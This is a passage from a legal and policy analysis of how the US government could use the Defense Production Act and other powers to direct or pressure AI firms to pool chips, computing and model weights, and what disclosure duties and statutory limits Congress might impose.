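Tariffs are also unusually easy to impose under a different power. York and Durante, of the Tax Foundation, list six statutes that Trump has used to impose them since January 2025. The president has fewer alternative powers for commanding AI companies, though there are some. Baker (2021), in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, rejected the idea that AI is ungovernable, partly because several existing laws give officials tools to regulate it for national security.

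If Congress excluded AI from Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA), the president could still try to reserve the chip maker's output under the Selective Service Act, which George H. W. Bush used during the DPA's lapse in 1991. The act lets the president order articles or materials for the armed forces if Congress has authorised buying them. If a manufacturer refuses, the president can take over its plant, which is a harsher penalty than any in Title I. However, the chips would have to be for military use, so a civilian AI programme would not qualify.

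The other two parts of the example order would be harder to replace. Hosting a cluster is a service, and model weights are at best an awkward fit for "articles or materials". The government could rent computing time if it had the money, but nobody sells the weights of the leading closed models. No other statute seems to match Title I's allocation power. A firm limit on Title I would therefore protect the developers better than the tariff ruling protected importers, but it would protect the chip maker least.

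### Leverage without an order

Officials can also use a power as leverage without invoking it. James Baker wrote, in a passage Rozenshtein quotes, that sometimes "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" to get a result through consultation. Rozenshtein applied this to the Pentagon's DPA threat against Anthropic in February 2026. Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change what the company did.

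The pressure did not change what Anthropic did, and the Pentagon dropped the DPA threat in favour of a supply-chain-risk designation. But Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute argued that blacklisting one company would show many others what the government was willing to do. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reported that private companies began moving away from Anthropic's tools within days. A board that might have refused a request from the programme office would now have to consider losing private customers as well as government contracts.

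Nobody can measure how much cooperation such threats produce, because a company that gives in early leaves no dispute to study. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms before the February deadline, but they may simply have wanted the contracts.

Limits on formal powers should weaken this kind of pressure too. Threats to use the DPA are frightening partly because lawyers disagree about how far Title I applies to AI, and Rozenshtein suspects the uncertainty may be the point. If Congress clearly barred orders to pool weights, a company's lawyers could tell its board that the threat was empty. Officials could still make other threats, such as cancelling contracts, but carrying them out would cost the company money without giving the government the company's model.

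### Contracts, shares and early access

A government with leverage over each company separately recombines the industry only when one office uses that leverage in a coordinated way, for instance by telling the chip maker whom to supply and the developers what to train. Three recent policies come close to this, to different degrees.

The first is a contract clause. In January 2026 Hegseth gave the Pentagon 180 days to make all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". The clause ties every developer to the state on the same terms and takes away its right to refuse particular uses of its model. But it doesn't give developers access to one another's models or give the Pentagon a say in what they train next.

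The clause could still make a later DPA order easier to defend. A company that already supplies the Pentagon with a model without usage restrictions can no longer argue that it does not sell such a model. It could still argue that it has never handed over its weights, unless it has also agreed to do that.

Government shareholding may be more serious, because a structural separation rule written for companies might not stop the state from owning parts of firms at every level. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press 2026) lists stakes of 15 per cent in MP Materials, 10 per cent in Trilogy Metals and 40 per cent in a smelting venture with Korea Zinc. The department's investments were mostly in minerals until January 2026, when it announced one in a missile business. Separately, the federal government agreed in August 2025 to take almost 10 per cent of the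 chip maker Intel.

Press argues that the Pentagon has never stated a legal basis for its stakes and that the likely justifications fail. MP Materials' filings refer to section 303 of the DPA, but that did not settle the legal basis. The deals have continued despite the uncertainty, perhaps because the companies wanted the money and few others could show enough injury to sue.

None of these stakes puts the companies under common direction. The Intel agreement gave the government no seat on the board, and a 10 per cent shareholder cannot tell a company whom to supply. Contracts often give the government more influence than shares do. The Pentagon also promised MP Materials a minimum price for its products for ten years, which gives the company a strong reason to stay on good terms with the department. The danger would be much greater if the government held large voting stakes in a chip maker,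 a cloud company and several developers at once.

The third policy is early access to new models. An executive order of June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government secure access to certain frontier models before release. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* says the order also created a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

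Each developer deals with the government separately under this framework, so the framework doesn't put them under common direction either. But it would give officials a good idea of which developer was ahead, which a programme office would need to know before choosing whose weights to demand. The order's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities does bring companies together, but only to find and fix flaws. How voluntary the framework is depends on what happens to a developer that declines, and Anthropic's experience four months earlier was not encouraging. The promise about licensing also lasts only as long as the order, which a president can replace.

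### Barring retaliation and capping shares

On 4 March 2026, Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, proposed one remedy for government pressure. His amendment to the DPA Modernization Act would have forbidden agencies to blacklist companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology in ways that could harm Americans. The House Financial Services Committee rejected it 25 to 16, along party lines, as Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* reported.

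Liccardo accepted that the Pentagon may ignore a supplier's advice or buy from someone else. He objected that companies "are being punished for seeking guardrails" (transcript in Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon's Misguided AI Posture*, 2026). He also warned that people cannot build trustworthy AI if they are afraid to speak honestly about its risks.

Warren Davidson, a Republican, replied that the amendment was "out of place" in a normally bipartisan bill and that the House had not yet settled its position on AI. The committee's chairman, French Hill, thought the DPA should be about managing scarcity and worried about undercutting the government's authority. He added that someone will always object to some uses in defence procurement, and that this does not make the government's response retaliation. Both men said they wanted to keep working with Democrats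 on AI policy.

Hill's last point is the hardest to answer, because an agency that drops a supplier can nearly always give a business reason. Liccardo's distinction still helps, because ending a contract is a purchasing decision, while telling other companies to stop dealing with the supplier is much harder to explain that way. A bar on retaliation for refusing contract terms might also have helped Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, which attributed the designation to the company's refusal of terms and not to its speech.

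The amendment would not have stopped the government from offering computing power, contracts or quick export licences to developers that shared their weights. A developer that refused would have faced no punishment, but it might soon have fallen behind its competitors. A bar on retaliation also protects only companies that are willing to refuse, and separation fails just as completely if all five companies in the example order are glad to join.

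A cap on government shareholding would be easier to enforce, because shares can be counted. Congress could limit the government to small, non-voting stakes, or forbid it to hold voting shares at more than one level of the separated industry. A cap could make it harder for the government to rescue a failing chip maker in wartime, but Congress could allow such a rescue by separate statute. Even a strict cap would stop the government only from becoming a common owner. It would not limit loans, guaranteed prices or large purchases, so companies could still come to depend on the government as a customer.

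### Making one statute the only route

To stop the government from switching to another power, Congress could name one statute as the only lawful way to direct AI companies in an emergency. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has a clause like this for halting dangerous models. But the clause covers only restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk, so it would not apply to a presidential order that companies pool their models for national defence.

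Surveillance law has had such a clause since 1978. After the wiretapping scandals of the Nixon years, Congress made the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and the criminal wiretap law the "exclusive means" of electronic surveillance in the United States. It also made unauthorised surveillance by officials a crime. In October 2001 George W. Bush nevertheless authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some international calls and emails without the court orders that FISA required.

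*The New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005. The Justice Department then argued that Congress had permitted it in September 2001 by authorising military force against those responsible for the attacks, although that authorisation did not mention surveillance. FISA's criminal provision had an exception for surveillance "authorized by statute", and the department claimed that the authorisation of force was such a statute. It also argued that FISA was unconstitutional if it did forbid the programme.

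This was a serious failure of an exclusivity clause. The surveillance ran outside FISA for more than five years, until the government placed it under the surveillance court's supervision in January 2007. A federal judge had ruled it unlawful in August 2006, but an appeals court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had listened to them.

The clause still had some effect. In March 2004 the Justice Department's leaders refused to certify part of the programme as lawful and prepared to resign, and Bush suspended that part. Once the public knew about the programme, the clause made it hard to defend, and the administration eventually asked Congress for new powers. In 2008 Congress tightened the wording so that only a statute that expressly authorises surveillance can count as an exception. It also gave the telephone companies that had helped immunity from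 lawsuits, which gave companies a reason to expect immunity the next time.

An AI statute could start with the 2008 wording, because Congress would probably pass a broad authorisation of force after a major attack, and a president's lawyers would look in it for permission to direct the AI industry. The clause would also have to override the older statutes by name, including the DPA, IEEPA and the Selective Service Act. A president who ignored the clause would be acting against the express will of Congress, where presidential power is weakest under *Youngstown*. The companies would have a better chance of bringing that argument to court than the plaintiffs in the surveillance case did, because each company would know that it had received an order.

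A clause that limits orders does not apply to a company that agrees, so Congress would need different wording to cover pressure. It could prohibit the result, barring any federal office from directing AI companies at more than one level, or several competing developers, except under the named statute, whether or not the companies consent. That would cover the voluntary agreements that section 708 of the DPA allows. It would also cover the vulnerability clearinghouse and ordinary contracts with several suppliers unless Congress wrote exceptions for both. Officials who wanted to recombine the industry would then try to present their actions as one of the exceptions.

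## Whether disclosure duties work when orders are secret

Officials who recombined the industry under a disputed exception could not be challenged until someone outside the programme found out. Members of Congress cannot vote on an order they do not know about, and the chip maker's displaced customers cannot sue over one. The reformers' package would therefore require disclosure to Congress and, in part, to the public. But federal agencies often fail to meet their existing disclosure duties, and a president can classify the most important part of an order.

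### Who learns what

A disclosure duty can take at least five forms.

| Duty | Who learns of the order | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to Congress | Committees or party leaders | Force a vote, hold hearings, refuse money |
| Publication | Everyone | Sue, campaign, check the expiry date |
| Public count | Everyone, but only the number of orders | Ask why the number has risen |
| Notice to affected firms | The chip maker's other customers, and each developer's competitors | Sue over lost supplies, or sue together |
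| Right to speak | Anyone the ordered firm chooses to tell | Depends on whom the firm tells |

A public count is the easiest of these to apply to secret orders, because it reveals the least. A single total would do little to expose a recombination, since the Pentagon puts priority ratings on hundreds of thousands of contracts a year and five more would not stand out. Congress could instead require a count of allocation orders, which are rare, sorted by level of the industry. If the count showed one office receiving chips, a cluster and three developers' models, readers would recognise a recombination even without the companies' names.

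Notice to affected firms would matter most to the developers. Under a secret order, each developer might think the government had asked no one else for weights, and would not know that its competitors' models were going to the same cluster.

### How agencies comply now

The National Emergencies Act requires the president to report to Congress every six months on emergency spending. Goitein told the Senate in 2024 that the executive branch had apparently stopped sending these reports more than 20 years earlier, except for emergencies that rest only on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. An emergency continues even if the president does not file these reports.

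The Defense Production Act (DPA) has a similar history. In 2009 Congress set up a committee of senior officials to coordinate use of the Act and report on it every year. It also told the president to appoint an executive director, but according to the Congressional Research Service, no president ever did. In 2014 Congress dropped the requirement to appoint a director and narrowed the committee's reports to Title I. Those reports should still cover the example order, but an annual report could reach Congress many months after the developers had handed over their weights.

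There is much better evidence on international agreements that presidents make without the Senate's consent. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the State Department to send Congress each agreement within 60 days of its taking effect. To test compliance for *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (2020), Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith sued for the memos that accompany the agreements sent to Congress. They obtained 5,689 memos, covering 1989 to 2017, and compared them with a commercial database that a law librarian had spent years building.

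The database held 2,027 agreements for which the department had produced no memo. The three scholars examined a random sample of 92 and thought that perhaps half were exempt, for example as treaties or trivial agreements. That left well over a thousand that the department should have reported. Some may have reached Congress anyway, because the department kept poor records and had, for example, misfiled the memo for a 2014 agreement that kept nearly 10,000 American troops in Afghanistan.

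About 40 per cent of the agreements that the department reported from 2006 to 2013 were reported late. The department published only 31 per cent of the reported agreements on its main website, partly because the law let it leave out minor ones.

Congress tightened the law in 2022. The department must now report every month and include important agreements that are not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* notes that the department must also give a "detailed description of the legal authority" for each agreement. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the first 18 months. Its *International Commitments* (2026) found that the department reported 90 of 311 agreements late, by an average of 2.3 monthly reports, and missed the publication deadline about half the time.

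Most of these failures look like neglect. *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (Hollis, 2026) explains that officials make their careers by negotiating agreements, while reporting them is thankless administrative work. Hollis, a law professor who once worked in the department's treaty office, thinks compliance has worsened since GAO's audit period ended in March 2025. An order to pool AI models would attract far more attention than a routine aid agreement, so officials would be less likely to forget to report it, but they would also have a stronger reason to hide it.

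### Annexes, new labels and gag orders

A president can publish an order and put its real instructions in a classified annex. Joe Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security had a classified annex. In the example order, the president might state publicly only that the government will secure computing capacity for national defence, then name the five companies and demand the weights in the annex.

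Congress can insist on seeing an annex, but members who read it cannot easily use what they learn. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in debate, and Senator Mike Gravel relied on that protection in 1971 to read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing. Few members have done the same, because their colleagues can punish them and they may lose access to secrets.

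Officials can also avoid a reporting duty by changing what they call a document. Until the 2022 reform, the duty to report international agreements covered only binding ones. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway assembled more than 3,000 nonbinding agreements in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*. The reform still exempts nonbinding agreements made under defence or intelligence powers. According to the Cato Institute (2026), the Defense Department alone had identified more than 6,000 nonbinding agreements when the three scholars sued for them. If a disclosure duty covered only "orders", the programme office could call the document transferring the weights a memorandum of understanding, as long as the developers signed it.

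A gag order bars the company itself from disclosing the government's demand. The FBI can demand certain customer records with a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval, and can forbid the recipient to reveal the letter. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company, received one in 2004 and sued. He could not publicly identify himself as the recipient until 2010, and a court did not lift the rest of the gag until 2015.

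In 2008 an appeals court held that the government must justify a gag order on a national-security demand to a judge if the recipient objects. Congress adopted a similar rule in 2015 and let companies publish how many of these demands they receive, but only in broad bands. In 2023 another appeals court ruled against Twitter, which wanted to publish exact figures.

Title I of the DPA has no gag provision, so a developer could announce an unclassified order immediately. If the government classified the order, employees who revealed it would risk prosecution. Anthropic could publicly refuse the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 because nobody had classified the dispute. A statute could let a company tell its lawyers, its board and the congressional committees about any order, classified or not, without the programme office's permission. Those people would need security clearances, which the executive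 normally grants, so Congress would also have to set a deadline for granting them.

### Orders that Congress has not seen

The executive also keeps draft orders ready for a president to sign in a crisis. Officials began writing these presidential emergency action documents under Dwight Eisenhower, as part of plans for governing after a nuclear attack. Goitein reports that 56 were in effect in 2017 and that nobody has published or leaked one. She found no evidence that any congressional committee had seen them, although the law requires presidents to tell at least some members of Congress even about covert operations.

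Outsiders know about the documents only from related records. Cold War drafts would have authorised the detention of "dangerous persons", searches under a general warrant and censorship of the news. In 2022 the George W. Bush presidential library released 500 pages about later reviews of the documents and withheld about 6,000 as classified. The released pages show that at least one draft concerned the president's powers over wire communications under the Communications Act.

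It is unknown whether any draft deals with AI. If one does, a president could sign the example order within minutes of a crisis, before anyone outside the executive had checked whether it was legal. Advance planning is sensible, and it is reasonable to keep the drafts from the public because publishing them could help an enemy. But that risk is a poor reason to withhold them from committees that already handle similar secrets.

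The *Congressional Power of the Purse Act* (2025), a U.S. House bill introduced by Democrat Brendan Boyle, would give two committees every existing draft within 15 days and each new or revised draft within three days. The committees could then challenge a doubtful legal theory before a president relied on it.

Even a strong right to see documents doesn't help much if officials don't keep them. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department advised Donald Trump that the Presidential Records Act, which requires presidents to preserve their records, is unconstitutional. American Oversight, a watchdog group that sued over the change, reports that White House guidance the next day made preservation voluntary and told staff to keep text messages only in narrow circumstances. A federal judge has since found that the act is probably constitutional. The dispute matters for recombination because officials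 may pressure companies by phone or text without signing an order.

### Leaks and legal duties

In the best-known case of disclosure changing policy, Edward Snowden's leak led to the end of bulk collection of phone records. Some members of Congress had known about the programme for years, because the law required the executive to inform the intelligence committees. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on one of them, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but he could not reveal the interpretation. The 2015 act that ended the programme also required the government to publish yearly counts of surveillance orders and, where possible, important rulings by the surveillance court.

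This is strong evidence against relying on secret notice alone, because the law changed only after voters learned what the committees already knew. But reformers cannot count on a leak, and Snowden's leak also exposed much lawful foreign intelligence work.

Legal duties have sometimes exposed misuse of secret orders without a leak. When Congress renewed the Patriot Act in 2006, it required the Justice Department's inspector general to audit national security letters. The audit, published in 2007, found that the FBI had understated its use of the letters in reports to Congress and had obtained phone records with informal "exigent letters" that the law did not authorise. The FBI stopped using exigent letters that year and tightened its controls.

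The 2022 reform of the Case-Zablocki Act also began with a legal duty. Hollis credits the work of Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith with leading Congress to act, and their evidence came from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The suit dated from 2017, so the reform took five years, which would be far too slow for an AI emergency. In both cases, someone outside the reporting agency had a right to its files and checked its reports against them.

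### Penalties for silence

A stronger duty would make an order void unless the president reported it within a set number of days. A fixed deadline matters because a vague one leaves room for delay. In 1986 Ronald Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and told officials not to inform Congress, although the law required notice "in a timely fashion". Congress and the public learned of the sales ten months later, from a Lebanese magazine.

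Under the NEA, nobody may use an emergency power until the president has publicly named the statute that grants it, and Boyle's bill would keep this rule. But naming a statute does not reveal what the president has ordered under it, and the rule does not cover Title I of the DPA. An AI statute would have to apply the rule to each order and require the president to report what each company must do.

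Someone must also be able to enforce the condition. A 1996 statute bars federal regulations from taking effect until the agency has sent them to Congress, but agencies have often failed to send them, and most courts have refused to intervene because the statute also bars judicial review. In the example order, the companies are best placed to enforce the condition. Congress could require each order to carry a receipt from the committees, which a developer's lawyer could check for without knowing any secrets. Congress would also have to amend section 707 of the DPA so that it no longer protects companies that obey an order without a receipt, because otherwise they would have little reason to check.

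An inspector could find orders that nobody had reported. For the example order, the inspector would need to enter the data centre and examine the cluster's access logs, which would show whose weights were there and who had used them. An inspector general inside the executive may not be independent enough. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. GAO is more independent because it works for Congress and the president cannot dismiss its head. Boyle's bill would let GAO interview officials and sue for documents in disputes over withheld spending, and Congress could give GAO the same powers over DPA orders.

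Congress has also tried cutting off money. In 1988–89 and 2005–07, if the State Department failed to report an international agreement on time, agencies could not spend money on it until Congress received the text. Hollis recalls that the department's lawyers disliked these restrictions, but thinks the restrictions did too little to secure real oversight. The high rate of late reports from 2006 to 2013 supports that judgement, although the cut-off applied for only the first two of those years. An agency could also regain access to the money just by sending the text late.

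The DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688) contains a weaker version. According to the Congressional Research Service, an agency that "has repeatedly failed to submit complete reports" on its use of the DPA would have its access to the DPA Fund deferred. The fund pays only for Title III, so the programme office could still give orders under Title I. The president's own budget director would impose the penalty. The bill would also create a dashboard of all DPA actions and require testimony after each annual report. These measures might help Congress notice a missing report, but they would not penalise anyone for it.

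A funding cut-off would work better if it took effect automatically the first time an agency missed a report, and if it covered all the money the agency spends under an order. The programme office would then break the Anti-Deficiency Act if it paid for chips or computing time. But copying model weights costs almost nothing, so the cut-off would do little to protect the developers.

### What would come out anyway

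The chip order would be hard to hide. Other customers would notice late deliveries within weeks, and a listed company must tell investors about some events that seriously affect its business. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that it now needed a government licence to export its H20 chip to China and expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. The government had told Nvidia about the requirement six days earlier and had not yet announced it.

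The transfer of weights could stay secret for much longer, because the developers would keep serving their customers. Even a three-day reporting deadline would come too late, so Congress would have to require notice before the copying began. The president could notify party leaders in both houses in a single secure call, followed by the written order, which would cause very little delay in a genuine emergency. The leaders could not stop the transfer by themselves, but they could ask for an immediate vote. Each developer would also know that someone outside the executive had seen all three orders.

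## Whether the law can keep one company's weights and data from another

A judge can order people to delete a file but cannot be sure that they have deleted every copy. The reformers' bar on sharing therefore has to take effect before anyone copies the files.

### How long a copy takes

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters are one trillion numbers. If each number takes two bytes, the weights fill two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A line that carries ten gigabits (ten billion bits) a second can move them in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

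| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Copying the weights on a 100-gigabit line | Under 3 minutes |
| Copying them on a ten-gigabit line | About 27 minutes |
| Copying them on a one-gigabit line | About 4.5 hours |
| First ruling for Anthropic in California in 2026 | 27 days |
| Vote in Congress under the reformers' package | Up to 30 days |

In those 30 days the ten-gigabit line could move the same model about 1,600 times. Security checks and setting up the new machines would probably take longer than the transfer. Training data, which is larger than the model, would take longer to move. A text collection of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), at about four bytes each, fills 60 terabytes and needs about 13 hours on the same line.

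A data centre can deliberately slow the copying of weights by limiting its outgoing traffic. If it capped all outgoing traffic at one megabyte a second, copying the weights would take 23 days, almost as long as the California court took to rule. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it was limiting outgoing traffic in this way to protect against theft. Such a limit protects less well against a government, which could order the company to lift it or to hand over the disks.

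### What section 705 protects

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the government demand information. According to the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, officials must first define the scope of an inquiry and check that no other agency has adequate data. If a company asks for confidentiality, anyone who wilfully publishes or discloses its information can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

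But the president can lift this protection by determining that secrecy is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". A president who had signed the example order would already have claimed that national defence required the developers to pool their weights, so he or she could easily make this determination.

Section 705 also doesn't define disclosure. The programme office could argue that putting three developers' weights on one cluster isn't disclosure if no competitor's employee reads them. Congress has written a more precise rule before. From 1953 to 1992, the section barred disclosing certain files of the Korean War price-control agency to other federal agencies as well as to the public, although the president could lift that bar too.

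It is doubtful that section 705 lets the government demand the weights themselves. Joe Biden's 2023 order used the section to ask who held the weights and how they protected them. The section mentions "records, and other writings", which might cover a file of numbers, but a developer could argue that Congress wanted facts about an industry, not its product.

Another provision lets a company keep its original records on its own premises if it gives the government a certified true copy. This suits paper much better than software, because a true copy of the weights is all the programme office wants. The company can instead agree with the government on a statement of what the records contain, which for a model might mean test results.

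The confidentiality rule may also expire while the government still has the information. Section 705 lets the president use its powers for two years after the DPA lapses, but the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* does not list it among the sections that survive a lapse. Prosecutors could still charge someone for a disclosure made before the lapse, but it is less clear whether they could for one made afterward.

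### How competitors may cooperate under section 708

According to the U.S. Code, a voluntary agreement among competitors under section 708 normally goes through these steps:

1. The president finds that national defence, or the programmes that prepare for it, may face a direct threat.
2. The president can delegate the work to a Senate-confirmed official. That official must consult the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition regulator, at least ten days before approaching companies, and needs the attorney general's approval to go ahead.
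3. The official issues rules for making and carrying out agreements, usually at least 30 days before they take effect.
4. The official chairs meetings at which the companies draft the agreement. The attorney general and the FTC's chair attend or send someone, and the official sends them a verbatim transcript.
5. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends Congress a copy.
6. The attorney general publishes a finding that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the purpose. The agreement can then take effect, for five years at a time.

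The attorney general and the FTC's chair monitor the agreement afterwards. A federal employee attends the companies' meetings, the companies keep records for inspection, and the attorney general can change or end the agreement at any time. Participants get a fairly narrow defence against antitrust suits. A company must prove that the agreement covered what it did and that the government actively supervised the agreement. It loses the defence if it acted in order to break antitrust law.

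These safeguards protect competition in general, but none of them forbids competitors to exchange weights. One requires the participants to be "reasonably representative" of their part of the industry, so an agreement limited to the three leading developers might have to admit others, which could spread the weights further.

Section 708 also gives a defence to companies that break a contract mainly because of something they did during an emergency to carry out an agreement. A developer that had promised to keep its business customers' data private might rely on this defence after merging the data with a competitor's.

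Donald Trump's munitions finding of 11 June 2026 used section 708. The text in the Federal Register (2026) cites limited production capacity, fragile supply chains and other bottlenecks, and delegates the power to arrange agreements to the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth. It does not mention AI or create any agreement by itself, and Hegseth still needs the attorney general's approval before consulting companies.

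Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary of war for industrial base policy, linked the finding to stockpile problems (Washington Examiner, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions*, 2026). He said companies would work together "in a way that would normally be problematic" in a competitive market (The Washington Times, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026) noted that it was unclear what the agreements would add to the administration's existing dealings with contractors. A president could make a very similar finding about AI by citing shortages of chips and computing power.

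A section 708 agreement can also join firms at different levels of an industry. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026) describes a consortium of nuclear companies that covers milling, conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, recycling and reactors. The department cleared a revised agreement in April 2026. Its notice repeats the legal test without explaining why a less anticompetitive arrangement would fail. An AI consortium could cover chips, cloud computing and models in the same way.

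The procedure is slow, which gives the developers some protection. Trump ordered the talks with nuclear companies in May 2025. The Energy Department issued its interim rule on procedures in August, and the Justice Department cleared the revised agreement eight months later. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) discusses the government's use of section 708 against COVID-19. Trump delegated the power on 27 March 2020, and an agreement on medical supplies took effect almost five months later, on 17 August.

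After an event that damages or destroys critical infrastructure, the president can let the official skip the ten-day consultation and publish the rules later. A cyberattack that disabled several data centres might qualify, but a rival country's progress in AI would not.

### Sharing for set purposes

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a better model for AI companies because it specifies what companies may share. They can exchange signs of a cyberattack, such as the address of a malicious server, and methods of stopping one. Before sharing, they must remove any personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. The act protects companies that follow these rules from lawsuits, including antitrust suits.

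The government may use what it receives only for listed purposes, such as responding to cyber threats or preventing deaths. The act also gives agencies no authority to require companies to share, or to make sharing a condition of a contract. Congress could expressly prohibit both for AI, which would help developers the government was pressing to cooperate.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, counts 35 industry groups in the campaign to renew the act. The dispute in Congress has lasted more than a year, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The groups' lobbying is good evidence that companies value the legal protection, but not that the sharing prevents attacks.

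Much of the cooperation that AI safety might require would fit this model. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that developers could use section 708 to share information about dangerous capabilities, do joint safety research or agree on a pace for larger training runs. It thinks fear of antitrust enforcement has held such cooperation back. Developers could do most of this without exchanging weights, since they can describe a dangerous capability in a report and give the size of a training run as a single number.

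### Payment for a trade secret

A developer could also argue that the government had taken its property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto challenged a pesticide law that let regulators use its test data to assess competitors' products. The law required competitors to pay for some of this use and also let regulators publish some of the data. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use.

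The Court found a possible taking only for data that Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality. It also refused to block the law Monsanto was challenging, because the company could seek compensation afterwards.

The case therefore requires the government to pay for a transfer of weights but does not prevent the transfer. Even a very large award might not deter the programme office, because the government usually pays such judgments from a permanent fund rather than the agency's own budget. A court would also struggle to set the amount, because the developer's loss would depend on how long it would otherwise have stayed ahead of the competitors that now had its model.

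The developers would have a better claim than Monsanto in one respect, because the example order would force them to hand over their data, while Monsanto chose to submit its data in order to sell pesticides. But Congress could weaken later claims by passing a licensing law that warned developers that the government might share whatever they submitted for approval.

The right to compensation applies when the law authorises the government to take something. If a statute instead banned the transfer, a developer could ask a judge to stop it, as the steel companies did in 1952.

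### What the rubber companies shared

The best argument against a complete ban is that pooling knowledge has worked in wartime. Japan's conquests after Pearl Harbor cut the United States off from about 90 per cent of its natural rubber. On 19 December 1941, Standard Oil of New Jersey and the four largest tyre makers agreed to share patents and technical information about synthetic rubber. A government agency, the Rubber Reserve Company, oversaw the agreement.

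The companies adopted a common recipe, and the government paid for the plants they ran. Output of the main type of synthetic rubber rose from about 230 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1945. Some of the sharing came under legal pressure. In March 1942 Standard Oil settled an antitrust case over its dealings with the German company IG Farben, partly by agreeing to license its rubber patents without charge during the war.

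After the war the rubber companies kept what they had learned from one another and continued to compete in tyres, so pooling technical knowledge did not destroy competition. This is only mildly reassuring for AI, because a company that knew the rubber recipe still needed an expensive plant and experienced staff to use it, while a company that obtained a competitor's weights could run the finished model on computers it already rented.

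### A limit in plain words

A limit for AI could read as follows:

> In an emergency, the government may use a developer's model where it is already hosted. No official may order, arrange or pay for the merging of competitors' training data or the transfer of the model's weights to a place where a competitor can copy or run them. These rules apply even if the companies agree.

Under the first sentence, the programme office would send questions to the model and receive answers, as customers do now. The developer would keep the weights in the data centre it already used. The government could still reserve chips and computing time, and pay several developers to work on the same problem separately.

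This would meet most of the government's needs in an emergency. Pooling weights is of limited use, because engineers generally cannot merge the weights of models with different designs into a better model. A programme to build one stronger American model would gain more from combining the developers' data, training methods and researchers. The limit would block the combining of data, but training methods and researchers would need their own rules.

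Training methods are especially hard to protect, because an engineer can explain one in a conversation. The DPA lets agencies hire experts outside the normal civil service rules and create a reserve of executives for emergencies. If the programme office recruited from all three developers, its staff could learn each company's methods and later take them to a competitor. Congress could require staff to wait before joining a competitor, but a long wait would discourage good people from serving.

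The last sentence of the limit is the most controversial, because companies can normally license their technology to anyone they like. Without it, though, a section 708 agreement could produce the same pool of weights as a compulsory order. Congress could ban only sharing that officials had arranged, and leave private licences to antitrust law and the separation rule.

### Exceptions and their loopholes

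Developers should be able to share safety findings and warn one another of threats. A finding might include a description of how a model misbehaved, the test that revealed it and a way to fix it. But officials could call a whole set of weights a safety finding because investigators needed it to reproduce a failure. The exception for safety sharing should therefore list what companies may share, as the 2015 act does, and expressly exclude weights and training data.

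Some failures happen only when two companies' models interact. Investigators could usually reproduce them by leaving each model in its own data centre and passing messages between the two. If they needed to examine a model's internal workings, a neutral inspector could visit the developer.

Using a model without moving its weights also leaves a loophole. If the programme office let a competitor put millions of questions to a developer's model, the competitor could train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation, and copy many of the original's abilities without having its weights. The ban should cover this, and Congress could start from the wording of the July FRONTIER Act, which already extends its orders to models trained largely on another model's outputs.

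A developer may sometimes need to move its weights quickly, for instance if hackers have breached its data centre. The law could allow a move to a secure facility that no competitor can enter. But if only the government's cluster met the security standard, all three developers' weights might end up there. Congress could require separate machines for each developer and let each hold the encryption keys to its own weights. Some processors can keep data encrypted while they work on it and release it only to approved software. However, researchers have defeated such protections when they had physical access to the machines, as the government would to its own cluster.

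Anyone permitted to copy weights or data should have to delete the copy when the emergency ends, along with any backups and any models that the programme built from it. Regulators have some experience with this. In 2021 the FTC required the photo app company Everalbum to delete algorithms it had developed with users' photos. But an inspector can only check access logs and known machines, and cannot prove that nobody kept a disk, so a deletion duty is a poor substitute for preventing copies that the law doesn't allow.

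Penalties would also have to be much heavier than section 705's $10,000 fine. The federal law on trade-secret theft allows prison terms of up to ten years for individuals and fines for companies of up to $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater. That law exempts otherwise lawful government activity. A clear ban on transferring weights might put transfers outside that exemption by making them unlawful, but the president could still pardon the officials involved.

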